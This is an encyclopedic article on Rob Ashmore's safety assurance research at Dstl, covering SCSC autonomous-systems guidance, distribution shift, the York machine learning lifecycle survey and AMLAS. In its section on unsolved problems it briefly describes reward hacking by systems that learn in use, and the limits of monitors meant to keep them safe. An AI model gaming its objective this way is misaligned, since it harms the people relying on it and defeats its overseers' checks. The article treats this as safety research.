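# Rob Ashmore: safety assurance researcher at the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory

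## Ashmore's posts, affiliations and publications

Rob Ashmore is a safety researcher who has published on software, autonomous systems and machine learning while working at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence. Most of this work is about assurance, which means producing evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Nearly all of it is technical, and Ashmore wrote most of it with co-authors.

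### Posts and fellowships

Ashmore signed *The importance of intent* (2019), a short University of York article on requirements in machine learning, as "Dstl Fellow". The same page describes Ashmore as a Programme Fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a York programme on the safety of robotics and autonomous systems. The University of York's *Programme Fellows* also gives Ashmore's job title as "Dstl Fellow", but neither page explains what a Dstl Fellow does or how senior the post is. AAIP fellows came to York from industry, regulators and other universities, brought their own projects and took what they learned back to their employers. According to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for assuring machine learning, Ashmore did the research as a Visiting Fellow of the AAIP, which is probably the same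 fellowship under another name.

*Developing Critical Software in the Modern Threat Environment* (Stevens, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) and *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2022) both give Ashmore's address as Dstl, Portsdown West. Dstl does scientific and technical work for UK defence and security, and keeps in-house only work that government must do itself for reasons of security or international collaboration. According to *Progress and challenges in Defence R&D for operational Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Stockel, 2023), Dstl had about 4,500 staff on four sites, turned over about £875 million and spent about £450 million with industry.

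Outside the laboratory, Ashmore edited *Mathematics Today*, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), a British professional body. In a 2020 *Editorial* for the magazine, Ashmore described becoming chair of its editorial board after some years as a member, and mentioned "spending most of my career working with computers and embedded electronics". The editorial lists Ashmore as a Chartered Mathematician, Chartered Scientist and Fellow of the IMA. The next editor, who took over in July 2025, wrote in the IMA's *An Engineer's Non-Apology* that Ashmore's term had begun in 2019, and was pleased that Ashmore was "sticking around". The byline of *Meet a Member*, an interview by Ashmore, accordingly lists Ashmore as a board member.

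The latest dated evidence that Ashmore worked at Dstl is *Maths*, an IMA editorial that Ashmore signed with a Dstl affiliation in February 2024. No traceable biography or conference programme gives Ashmore's education or any post before Dstl.

### Assurance and the assurance case

A test result alone rarely settles whether a system is safe to use. Somebody has to explain why the result, together with any other evidence, justifies trusting the system in a particular setting. Engineers call this structured argument an assurance case, or usually a safety case when the claim is about safety.

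For a robot that carries linen along hospital corridors, the top claim of the safety case is that the robot will not injure anyone there. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer splits it into two smaller claims, that the sensors detect a person at least three metres away and that a fully loaded robot stops within two metres. Trial records can support the first and brake measurements the second. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence and the smaller claims to the top claim. A reviewer might object that the case doesn't cover sensor failure, or that the trials used only standing adults when some people in the corridors are in wheelchairs. The developer then has to find more evidence or make a more limited claim.

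Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a booklet for general readers, treats such objections as part of the work. It says developers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find no negative evidence, they probably have not looked hard enough. It also says that assurance is not a guarantee, because even a good case leaves some risk. The amount of evidence a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad the failure would be, how many copies will run, and for how long. A transatlantic airliner needs a great deal of evidence, while a few machines used briefly may need less.

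### Coded software and learned software

Safety engineers built their methods around software that people design and write. They start with a requirement for the whole system and break it into smaller ones until a programmer can code each piece. Ashmore's example in the York article is a rule that an aircraft's engine thrust reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Engineers have to decide which sensor readings count as "on the ground" before anyone can code the rule. If they record each decision, an assessor can trace a piece of code back to the original requirement and use tests of that piece as evidence that the system meets it.

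Machine learning removes the middle of this chain. Developers can get software to recognise British road signs without writing down what a stop sign looks like. They collect labelled photographs and run a training algorithm, which adjusts a model until its answers match the labels well enough. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model", so any assurance argument has to deal with the data explicitly. Ashmore also counts this reliance on data as an advantage, because developers can use machine learning where they can gather examples of the right behaviour but cannot describe it precisely.

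In Dstl's comparison, an AI developer can still produce individual pieces of evidence for an assurance case, but they do not fit together as well as they would for a traditional system. A failed test is also less useful, since it can be hard to know how to change the algorithm in response.

It is also hard to measure whether a neural network has been tested enough. Testers of conventional software guard against unwanted extra behaviour partly by measuring coverage, such as the share of the code's branches that their tests have exercised. Ashmore and Sharp point out that this assumes different behaviours come mainly from the structure of the code rather than from data. A neural network's behaviour comes largely from numbers set during training, so exercising every line of its code proves very little. This is presumably why three of Ashmore's papers concern test coverage or testing for neural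 networks.

### Publications, 2017 to 2023

Sixteen of Ashmore's publications from these years can be traced, excluding magazine editorials. Most appear in the *Rob Ashmore* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, or in the *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC* from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional body for system safety. The SCSC published five of the sixteen, including *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (2018) by Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, which came out of its working group on autonomous systems.

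- 2017: *Opportunities and Challenges of Third-Party Sustainment of Critical Software in Dependable Systems*, with Kate Gill (workshop paper)
- 2017: *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-traditional Software*, with E. Lennon (SCSC symposium)
- 2018: *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, with Rob Alexander and Andrew Banks (SCSC)
- 2018: *"Boxing Clever"*, on training data and distribution shift, with Matthew Hill (workshop paper)
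- 2019: *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, with Alec Banks (workshop paper)
- 2019: *Developing Critical Software in the Modern Threat Environment*, with Brian Stevens, Andrea Margheri and Vladimiro Sassone (SCSC symposium)
- 2019: *The importance of intent*, by Ashmore alone (University of York website)
- 2019: *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson (preprint, later in *ACM Computing Surveys*)
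- 2019: *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, with Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang, Daniel Kroening, James Sharp and Matthew Hill (conference summary and journal article)
- 2019: *DeepConcolic*, on testing and debugging neural networks, with the same five co-authors (conference paper)
- 2020: *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, with James Sharp (conference paper)
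- 2020: *Urban Maths: The Best of Both Worlds*, by Ashmore alone (*Mathematics Today*)
- 2021: *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, with Alec Banks (workshop paper)
- 2022: *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, with James Sharp (SCSC journal)
- 2022: *Programming Language Evaluation Criteria for Safety-Critical Software in the Air Domain*, with Andrew Howe, Rhiannon Chilton and Shamal Faily (workshop paper)
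- 2023: *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, on failures that defeat backup software, with James Sharp and Mark Hadley (SCSC)

The journal version of the survey has two dates in circulation: 2021 in the references of Ashmore and Sharp, and 2022 in dblp.

Every conference, workshop and journal paper here has at least one co-author, so it is rarely possible to tell which ideas are Ashmore's own. Ashmore and two co-authors state in the survey that they contributed equally. Ashmore's only solo research paper in dblp, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is older, from 2014. James Sharp is the most frequent co-author, on five of the sixteen papers. Sharp's speaker biography for the seL4 Summit lists a post as Senior Principal Scientist at Dstl and a background in independent technical evaluation for UK defence aerospace.

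### Critical software, attackers and new hardware

Stevens and Ashmore wrote the 2019 paper on critical software with Margheri and Sassone, both of the University of Southampton. They argue that people have long taken "critical software" to mean safety-critical software, and that this is now too narrow. Software can also be security-critical, if its failure exposes, corrupts or blocks access to information, or mission-critical, if failure stops it doing the job it exists for, as with the departure display at a railway station. They add that problems used to come mostly from unexpected inputs that no test had covered, but people now attack software deliberately, some of them with free, ready-made tools.

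Safety and security requirements can conflict. A safety engineer wants a train's emergency brake to be as easy as possible to use, while a security engineer might add two-factor authentication to prevent misuse. Stevens and colleagues therefore merged requirements from several safety and security sources into a single list of 27 expectations for anyone developing critical software. They wanted the list to be more detailed than the "4+1" principles, a short set of software safety principles from 2013, and less rigid than DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which has 71 objectives.

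Much of the list would be familiar to a safety engineer, such as tracing requirements through to tests. Other items come from security and call for developers to keep watching for newly discovered vulnerabilities and to write tests in which an attacker tries to defeat the partitions between pieces of software. Partitioning limits the spread of both accidental faults and hostile interference, which shows why the authors wanted one list and not a safety list with additions.

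The authors suggest using the list to organise audits or structure discussions between customer and supplier. They based it on existing standards and their own experience of conducting, assessing and auditing software development. They report no trial of it on a real project. They left out hazard assessment of the whole system because they assume a systems team will already have decided which functions are critical.

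In 2022, Ashmore and Sharp examined what a regulator should ask about a technology that has no safety standard yet. They separate the program from its substrate, the physical thing it runs on. A program can fail because its developer misunderstood the requirements, because it lacks some expected behaviour, or because it has some unexpected behaviour. They argue that nobody can write a full set of requirements for the substrate. A processor supports many different programs, and its behaviour depends on physics down to the level of electrons in transistors.

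They ask where a developer's expectations of the substrate might be wrong. Sometimes the substrate could behave as expected but does not, perhaps because of a bad configuration setting or because other software is competing for shared resources. Configuration can usually control these problems, but it cannot fix an expectation that is impossible to meet. For example, a developer used to single-core processors may assume that a program has a peripheral to itself for a while, which may never be true on a multi-core chip.

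Ashmore and Sharp apply the resulting topics to a machine-learned algorithm on a complex chip, a quantum computer and computation with biological materials. They also compare the topics with existing guidance on multi-core processors and find a match for all but one of the guidance's objectives, though they warn against reading much into such a simple check. The topics serve as an agenda for a conversation between developer and regulator. This depends on both sides understanding the technology in detail, which Ashmore and Sharp concede is not easy to achieve.

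### Dstl's wider programme

Dstl also contracted the consultancy Adelard, where Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that contain machine learning. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for the learned component, a sensor based on machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Each sets out claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two.

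Adelard's templates include a formal place for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. The reviewer's point about wheelchairs in the hospital corridor would be one. An author writes the doubt into the case, then answers it with further claims and evidence, so the case grows. Bloomfield and colleagues presented parts of the templates at two workshops with people from the ministry and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. They intended the templates to support a developer's own thinking, not as forms to fill in. They wrote that how to calculate the confidence left in a case after accounting for its doubts was still a research topic.

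Dstl's booklet covers similar ground without the notation. The laboratory calls it a "biscuit book" because readers can dip into it over tea and a biscuit. It starts with requirements, data, algorithms and computing hardware, moves on to whole systems and groups of systems, and also covers adversaries, law and ethics. It does not specify how much assurance is proportionate to a given risk. The booklet advises that engineers may have to build the safety controls from non-AI technology if nobody can make a convincing case for an AI component.

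Neither document credits Ashmore. Adelard's distribution list includes two other Dstl names, Alec Banks and Adam Jeffery. The booklet has no named authors, though its references include the survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson.

The ministry sponsored the research behind Ashmore's University of York article, but according to a notice at the end, the contents are the author's views, and readers should not take them as the ministry's views or as a reflection of its current or future policy. The 2019 and 2022 papers carry similar notices.

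## The Safety-Critical Systems Club's work on autonomous systems

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) brings together people who build, study or regulate systems that could injure someone if they fail. It holds a symposium each year, usually in February. In April 2017 the club published a report from its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), and by 2018 Ashmore was writing on the group's behalf.

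Rob Alexander of the University of York gave the reasons for the group in its terms of reference, *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (2018). Autonomous systems can cause accidents in new ways, and engineers may not be able to analyse them adequately with accepted methods. Existing standards did not cover these problems well enough. Alexander expected different industries to share many difficulties, so the group would write guidance that applied across industries. Anyone could join by signing up to a mailing list and accepting the copyright policy. The group planned to update its guidance every year until formal standards covered these problems adequately.

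### Working principles

Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues described the group's approach in their 2018 symposium paper, *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*. Members had seen earlier initiatives fail, often "drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and the authors chose their principles to avoid known problems. They were concerned with any system for which it was then hard to make a convincing safety argument, and saw no use in debating where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins.

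The group would address only problems specific to autonomy. A self-driving car needs sound brakes like any other car, but engineers already have guidance on brakes. The authors thought that people intimidated by the new problems could easily drift back to familiar ones, which would waste members' and readers' time.

They also chose to state objectives and leave the methods to developers, as DO-178C does for airborne software. Methods in such a young field were often unproven. Some objectives might not be achievable yet, and the group would say so where they knew this. They would work out the objectives by starting from particular tasks, environments and technologies. They expected people to solve many special cases before anyone could say much about autonomous systems in general.

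The group considered security and ethics only where they affect safety. An insecure system cannot be safe, but autonomy raises enough new security problems, including attacks on data, to occupy a safety group. Ashmore took a broader approach to security in the 2019 paper with Stevens and colleagues. The symposium paper described ethical decisions as important but outside the group's expertise, so the aim was only to understand what safety requirements such decisions might create.

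### An imaging system with no safe answer

Most of the 2018 paper is about a hypothetical medical system. A scanner takes an image of a patient, and a neural network chooses one of three answers. *Re-Image* means the patient needs another scan, *Treatment* starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, and *All-Clear* means no further action is needed. The network stops learning before the hospital uses it, so the same image always gets the same answer.

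This machine has no safe state to fall back on, unlike many others, such as a train, which can stop. *Treatment* harms a healthy patient, and *All-Clear* leaves a sick one untreated. Even *Re-Image*, which seems cautious, worries a healthy patient unnecessarily and delays treatment for a sick one. The patient is safest when the diagnosis is correct.

Alexander and colleagues admit that the system is unrealistically simple. They chose it partly for its simplicity, because engineers who cannot show that this device is safe have little chance of doing so for a self-driving car.

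### Problems close to a solution

The authors sorted the device's problems by difficulty. One problem they considered nearly solved was checking that images in use resemble those used to train and test the network. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and it comes in three kinds. The definitions below follow the paper, and the examples are added for illustration.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs. The hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images.
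- **Prior probability shift** is a change in how common each correct answer is. The device learned from a population in which 5% of patients needed treatment, and a specialist clinic starts using it on patients of whom 40% do.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Doctors decide to treat smaller growths than before, so an image that used to mean *All-Clear* now means *Treatment*.

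A monitor that checks only images could miss the change in medical practice, because the images may look the same. Techniques existed to detect each kind of shift, but nobody had settled what counts as adequate detection in a safety-critical system. The authors expected developers and regulators to work this out on real products. Shift is normal in long-lived systems. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a data-checking tool, lists changing seasons, degrading sensors and changing populations among the causes of shift.

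Human checks also looked fairly easy to arrange. A doctor could review a regular sample of the device's diagnoses. This would show how often the doctor and the device disagreed, but not which of them was right. To find that out, the hospital would have to follow patients over time and count, for example, how many came back with symptoms after an *All-Clear*.

Sampling also leaves most mistakes uncorrected. If the device makes 100,000 diagnoses a year and gets 100 wrong, a doctor who checks one in 100 at random will see, on average, one of those mistakes.

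A developer might instead describe the device as "advisory" and leave the decision to a doctor. Alexander and colleagues point out that this is easier to claim than to justify. The doctor needs an independent way to check the advice. Investigators must also accept that a doctor can reasonably ignore the device and still have a bad outcome, because a doctor who expects automatic blame will tend to follow the device. Even a careful doctor may come to trust the device too much and stop checking.

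### Problems without a clear solution

The authors doubted that anyone could safely deploy anything significant by solving only the easier problems. Developers also need a convincing way to test a trained network, but there were several competing approaches and none was clearly best.

A separate team should test the finished network on data that its developers have not used, but the authors could not say how independent that data has to be. If both teams collect images from the same scanner, for instance, a network that has learned a quirk of that scanner may pass the test and then fail at another hospital.

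Labelling the data correctly is another difficulty. Hospital records could supply both the original diagnosis and the patient's eventual outcome, which sometimes disagree. The data should include awkward cases, such as images that the scanner corrupted, which experts may struggle to diagnose.

Testers of conventional software try to provoke known faults, such as arithmetic overflow, but the group knew of no generally accepted list of faults to provoke in neural networks. One known fault was the adversarial example, an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer.

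At worst, a single failure of the imaging device causes one unnecessary death. A vehicle full of passengers requires much more confidence, and the authors thought statistical testing would need too much data to provide it. They expected that engineers would need to analyse the network itself mathematically.

The authors mention the size of the largest box-shaped region that contains no sample as one measure of how well the data covers the possible inputs.

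### Boxes around the data

The working group's guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019), cites Ashmore and Hill's 2018 workshop paper, "Boxing Clever", on identifying typical samples and outliers in a data set. The simple, invented example below shows how boxes can reveal gaps and flag unfamiliar inputs. It may not match Ashmore and Hill's own procedure.

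Suppose developers record the patient's age and the image's brightness for each of eight training scans. They then draw the smallest box that fits around each cluster of scans.

| Cluster | Scans (age, brightness) | Box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger patients, bright images | (25, 70), (30, 80), (35, 75), (40, 65) | Age 25–40, brightness 65–80 |
| Older patients, dim images | (60, 30), (65, 40), (70, 20), (75, 35) | Age 60–75, brightness 20–40 |

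A new scan comes from a 30-year-old and has a brightness of 25. Each value is within the range of the training data, where ages run from 25 to 75 and brightness from 20 to 80. But the data contains no dim image of a young patient, so the scan falls outside both boxes and a monitor would flag it.

The developers could have found this gap before the device went into use. The full range covers 50 years and 60 units of brightness, an area of 3,000. The largest empty box inside it runs from age 25 to 60 and from brightness 20 to 65. Its area is 35 × 45 = 1,575, just over half the total.

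Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether such a gap matters. Alexander and colleagues give the example of iris petals, whose length and width are related. Very short, very wide petals do not occur in nature, so nobody should expect a model to classify them. Dim scans of young patients probably do occur, so the developers should collect some.

Tight boxes also cause false alarms. A scan with a brightness of 66 from a 42-year-old falls outside both boxes, although it is very close to a training scan. The developers could add a margin, but then the monitor would let more unfamiliar scans through. The guidance describes the same trade-off for any statistical detector of shift.

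The guidance suggests that a model may be more suitable for inputs inside the convex hull of its training data, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. A scan from a 50-year-old with a brightness of 50 lies inside that shape but outside both boxes. Whether to flag it depends on how well the model performs between the clusters. Real images have thousands of pixels, so developers would probably have to reduce them to a few features before boxes like these were very useful.

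### Problems that may have no solution

Systems that keep learning while in use are among the hardest problems in the 2018 paper. Such a system may find a harmful way to satisfy its formal definition of good behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also try unsafe actions to learn from them. If a system does all its learning before release, developers at least have a chance to catch bad behaviour first.

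Engineers could add a monitor built from conventional software, but Alexander and colleagues thought it might be difficult to give the learning system enough freedom to be useful while the monitor still guaranteed safe behaviour overall.

Separately designed systems may also interact badly. Each make of self-driving car might be safe by itself but unsafe when mixed with other makes, much as simple trading algorithms have together caused sudden market crashes. A central authority could simulate all the cars together, but it would have to show that the simulation was realistic and keep up with every software update. It would also need a fair way to settle conflicts, or the first manufacturer to reach the market would gain an advantage.

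No safety argument can cover every unforeseen threat, and new technology makes such threats more likely. In one example, researchers fooled a car's vision system by putting small stickers on road signs. The group planned to state that problems in this category were not currently tractable, so that developers would not waste effort on them. It also planned to describe for basic researchers what a solution would have to achieve.

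### Proposals the group rejected

The authors were equally blunt about some popular proposals, such as letting self-driving cars build up enough miles on the road to prove their safety statistically. The mileage is evidence about the whole system, and nobody can connect parts of it to parts of the design. The authors argue that if the manufacturer changes anything, all the evidence becomes invalid. Most miles are also "boring", while the emergencies that matter are rare.

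This is a strong argument against relying on mileage alone, though "all" may go too far. In the 2019 guidance, Alexander and colleagues wrote that how much testing carries over between variants of an algorithm depends on the situation. A developer might therefore be able to argue that some evidence still applies after a small change.

According to the paper, explanations of individual decisions can help during development or after an accident, but nobody could inspect enough of them to gain confidence in a system's behaviour as a whole.

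They also rejected the idea of assuring machines through training and examinations, the way people assure human workers or guide dogs. A driving test can be short because examiners can rely on how people apply their learning to new situations. Adversarial examples showed that machine learning generalises differently, since a tiny change that no person would care about can alter the answer. Machines would at least need very different tests, and this kind of assurance might not work for them at all.

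### The guidance and its versions

The group released version 1 of its guidance at the February 2019 symposium. The University of York's record of Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues (2019) lists 20 authors and 66 pages. Each entry in the guidance states an objective in one sentence, explains why it matters for safety and suggests ways to meet at least part of it. Developers can use other methods if they have evidence that they have met the objective.

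Objective COM2-4, for example, reads "Adverse effects arising from distribution shift should be protected against." The 2018 paper called for data in use to be statistically indistinguishable from the development data, but in explaining this objective, Alexander and colleagues warned against too rigid a comparison. A model should be able to handle inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, and developers may have deliberately added extra rare cases to that data. A statistical match can also mislead. If values are spread symmetrically around zero, reversing every sign changes what the data means but leaves the distribution the same.

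Objectives can conflict. One objective is explainable behaviour, but doctors who learn from an explanation that the word "unusual" in their notes strongly affects a diagnosis may start to write differently, which would cause a distribution shift.

Version 1 covered only the computation that turns an input into an output, including its data, software and hardware. It therefore dealt with detecting shift and left the response for later. Version 2 (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020), which has 112 pages and 18 authors, added objectives for the surrounding architecture and for the complete vehicle or device. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) acknowledged that nobody had yet applied the objectives across an entire autonomous system.

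By version 3, the group had tried the guidance on several projects. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) reported that these trials had led the group to clarify one objective and drop another, though it still did not consider the objectives "proven through use". The group had also removed a line that let developers argue that an objective need not be considered, so they could now argue only for treating it superficially.

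Objective ARC1-5 in version 3 requires the rest of the system to tolerate wrong outputs. The group reasoned that even the best learned component is likely to make errors orders of magnitude more often than traditional safety-critical software. It suggests three designs:

- A conventional program checks each output and has the component try again if the output is wrong.
- Several learned components vote, although they may make the same mistakes if they share much of their training data.
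- A switch hands control to a conventional program that performs less well but always behaves safely.

The last design would not suit the imaging device from 2018, because it has no answer that is always safe.

The club published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* in February 2024, along with supporting material that compares version 3 with other guidance. Its publication list, which runs to May 2026, includes no later version. The University of York recommends version 3 as complementary reading in its guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments. The group now calls itself the *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* and gives Philippa Ryan as its contact.

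Versions 1 to 3 list Ashmore as a Dstl contributor. Under the terms of reference that Alexander wrote, the group lists its contributors without identifying who wrote what, so no particular objective can be credited to Ashmore. Some of Ashmore's research informed the guidance. Besides "Boxing Clever", version 1 cites the 2017 paper with Lennon on non-traditional software and a 2019 symposium paper with Bhopinder Madahar on diversity in autonomous systems.

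## The machine learning survey written with the University of York

The working group told developers what to achieve and left the choice of methods to them. During the AAIP fellowship, Ashmore worked with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the University of York on *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of the methods then available for machine learning. The three contributed equally, and the AAIP paid for part of the work. They released the paper as a preprint in May 2019, and in July the university invited comments while a journal reviewed it. *ACM Computing Surveys* later published the 39-page refereed version.

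### What a requirement is for

In the February 2019 University of York article on intent, Ashmore had worked through the rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only on the ground. Suppose engineers fit a switch to each main undercarriage strut to detect the aircraft's weight, and the software reports "on ground" when both switches give a signal. If one switch breaks, the aircraft lands without reverse thrust. The engineers could also accept a signal from one switch if the wheel on that side is turning fast enough. But in a crosswind the aircraft may land tilted, with its weight on one strut, and on a wet runway that wheel may slide instead of turning.

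The rule doesn't mention rain or broken switches. Ashmore found these cases by asking what the rule was for and in which conditions it still had to hold. For machine learning, Ashmore asked how the training data represents each case and how the tests deal with it. Ashmore admitted that these questions can be hard to answer, since data on some failures is difficult or even unethical to collect.

In the survey, Ashmore and colleagues make a related argument, citing the 2017 symposium paper by Ashmore and Elizabeth Lennon. They suggest that an independent review of the requirements may matter even more for machine learning than for conventional software, because machine learning has no traceable chain from requirement to code.

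### A road-sign classifier in four stages

Ashmore and colleagues divide the machine learning lifecycle into four stages, from collecting data to using the model in a finished system. Across the four stages they list 14 desiderata, the properties that each stage's output should have to support an assurance case. One of their examples is a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car.

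| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Desiderata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data management | Requirements for the model | Training data and separate verification data | Relevant, Complete, Balanced, Accurate |
| Model learning | Training data | A trained model and a report on its shortcomings | Performant, Robust, Reusable, Interpretable |
| Model verification | The trained model and the verification data | A verified model and the results of tests and proofs | Comprehensive, Contextually Relevant, Comprehensible |
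| Model deployment | The verified model and its evidence | The model at work inside the car | Fit-for-Purpose, Tolerated, Adaptable |

In the data management stage, the developers collect and label photographs of signs, and create artificial ones where real ones are scarce. A set that contained only German signs would not be Relevant. A Complete set covers the conditions the car will meet, in suitable combinations. If every stop sign in the photographs had a hedge behind it, the model might learn to look for hedges. Accurate data is free of serious sensor and labelling errors, though people can disagree about the right label. The survey gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

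Balanced data has enough examples of each kind of sign. Suppose, for example, 100 of 10,000 test photographs show stop signs, and a model gets the other 9,900 right but recognises only 20 of the stop signs. Its accuracy is 99.2%, yet it misses four stop signs out of five. A model that never answered "stop" would still score 99%. Developers can report results for each sign separately, collect more photographs of the rare sign, or repeat the ones they have.

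In **model learning**, developers choose a type of model and a loss function, which is a formula for how bad each mistake is. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Dstl's booklet warns that people often overlook how the loss function relates to the requirements. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit is much worse than many other errors, so the loss function should penalise it more.

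A Performant model does well on measures that matter for the car. A Robust one still works when conditions differ from those in the training data, for example on a flooded road. Developers can build parts of a Reusable model into other systems. People can analyse why an Interpretable model gave a particular answer, though making a model simple enough for this often makes it somewhat less accurate.

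**Model verification.** Testers try the model on photographs that its developers have not used. If it fails, the developers go back to the data or the training. Comprehensive verification covers every requirement and operating condition, as well as the desiderata from the earlier stages.

The results should also be Contextually Relevant. For a car, robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast. In 2019, a mathematical proof could guarantee that the model would give the same answer for every image within a small numerical distance of a given photograph, but it was hard to translate that distance into an amount of fog or mud. DeepTest, a testing tool for self-driving cars, instead adds realistic fog or lens distortion to an image and checks whether the answer changes.

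Comprehensible results help someone fix the problem. For example, Ashmore and colleagues quote a finding from earlier research that a model "does not identify white cars driving away from us on forest roads", from which a developer can tell which photographs to collect next.

### Four kinds of input

To judge whether data is Complete, developers need to know what it should cover. Ashmore and colleagues define four sets of inputs:

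- **Input domain (I):** everything the software can accept.
- **Operational domain (O):** the part of I that the model may be expected to receive in its intended use.
- **Failure domain (F):** the part of I that it may receive if something else in the system fails.
- **Adversarial domain (A):** the part of I that it may receive during an attack.

The input domain is enormous. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^65,536 forms (a number with more than 157,000 digits), nearly all of which look like television static.

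The authors use a camera example to explain the difference between O and F. A fly on the lens belongs in the operational domain (O) because it comes from the environment, while a cracked lens belongs in the failure domain (F) because part of the system has broken. In Ashmore's aircraft example, the wet runway would be in O and the broken switch in F.

Developers also find these cases in different ways. They can learn about flies and rain by studying where the car will drive. They find failures by going through the system's design and asking what could break and whether the effects would reach the model. A camera failure might not reach it if, for example, the car discards images from any camera that fails its self-test. Developers can also try known attack methods, but not ones that nobody has thought of yet.

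Dstl's booklet uses the same four domains but counts failure and adversarial inputs as part of the operational domain. A developer who claims to have covered the operational domain should therefore state whether they mean the booklet's definition or the survey's, because only the booklet's includes broken cameras and attacks.

### Tolerating wrong answers

Like the working group, Ashmore and colleagues want the rest of a safety-critical system to tolerate an occasional wrong output from the model. To do so, the system has to detect the error and replace the output with something usable.

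Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, its environment, its internal state or its outputs. An input monitor might look for distribution shift, for instance with Ashmore and Hill's boxes. An output monitor might reject a 70 mph limit on a street that the car's map shows as residential. The system could then substitute a value from a conventional program, a fixed safe value or the model's last good output.

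None of these substitutes is always safe. The last good speed limit may be wrong if the car has just left a motorway. Stopping may not be safe either. Dstl points out in its booklet that a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway.

The monitor also has to be accurate. Suppose a model gives one wrong output in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of them. Only one output in 100,000 is both wrong and undetected. But if the monitor also rejects 2% of the correct outputs, it raises about 20 false alarms for every wrong output, and the car spends much more time on substitutes than it needs to. The survey lists this trade-off, which the 2018 symposium paper also raised, as an open problem.

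The other two deployment desiderata concern changes to the model or the system it runs in. A model that is Fit-for-Purpose in one system may not be in another, and even a move to hardware that stores numbers less precisely can affect its accuracy. An Adaptable model is easy to update safely. A car's owner might allow updates only while the car is parked, empty and locked. A system that cannot stop could keep two copies of the model and update the one not in use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson add in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, a guidance page based on the survey, that some applications may need weekly or even nightly updates.

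### The 35 open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues list 35 problems that were still unsolved in 2019: 11 in data management, 10 in model learning, 8 in verification and 6 in deployment. Two of the deployment problems concern the independence of models trained on the same data and diversity within a fleet.

Developers with few photographs of signs in heavy snow may generate some with a simulator. If the simulated snow differs from real snow, the model may learn to cope only with the simulated kind. Testers who use the same simulator may not notice. Showing that artificial data represents the real world was an open problem.

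Researchers had proposed several measures of how thoroughly a set of tests covers a model or its possible inputs. Nobody had shown what a particular score meant in practice, so an assessor had no good basis for demanding, say, 90%. Ashmore and his co-authors were not sure that one threshold could suit every application.

To save time and computing power, developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained, but they may inherit its faults. Ashmore and his co-authors thought that some assurance evidence could be reused along with the model, but only if the assumptions behind that evidence still held in the new system.

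Most of the 11 data problems have little to do with the learning process, and the authors thought researchers had neglected them. For example, they found few methods for making data Accurate. They suggested this might be because researchers mostly used ready-made data sets, such as the image collection ImageNet, and so gave less thought to collecting and checking data.

### AMLAS

The survey describes many methods but does not explain how to assemble their results into a safety case. York researchers later developed a procedure for this, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write that the survey "provided the initial basis for the development of AMLAS". They also adopt the survey's four desiderata for data. Paterson and Calinescu co-wrote both papers,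 but Ashmore did not co-write the AMLAS paper.

AMLAS has six stages, and the last four match those of the survey. In the first two, which are new, engineers work out what the model must do for the whole system to be safe, then turn this into measurable requirements. Each stage comes with a pattern for a safety argument, which developers fill in with the details of their own system. The University of York has also released a tool that guides users through the process, according to its *Safe machine learning*.

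Paterson and colleagues again use British road signs as their example. Their model has to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False reports of a stop sign have to occur in fewer than 1% of frames. They turn these figures into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score that combines detection and location. The model has to reach this score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

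Testers would have to apply the 95% figure to each sign separately. If they pooled the frames from all the signs, a detector could miss one sign in 20 completely and still pass.

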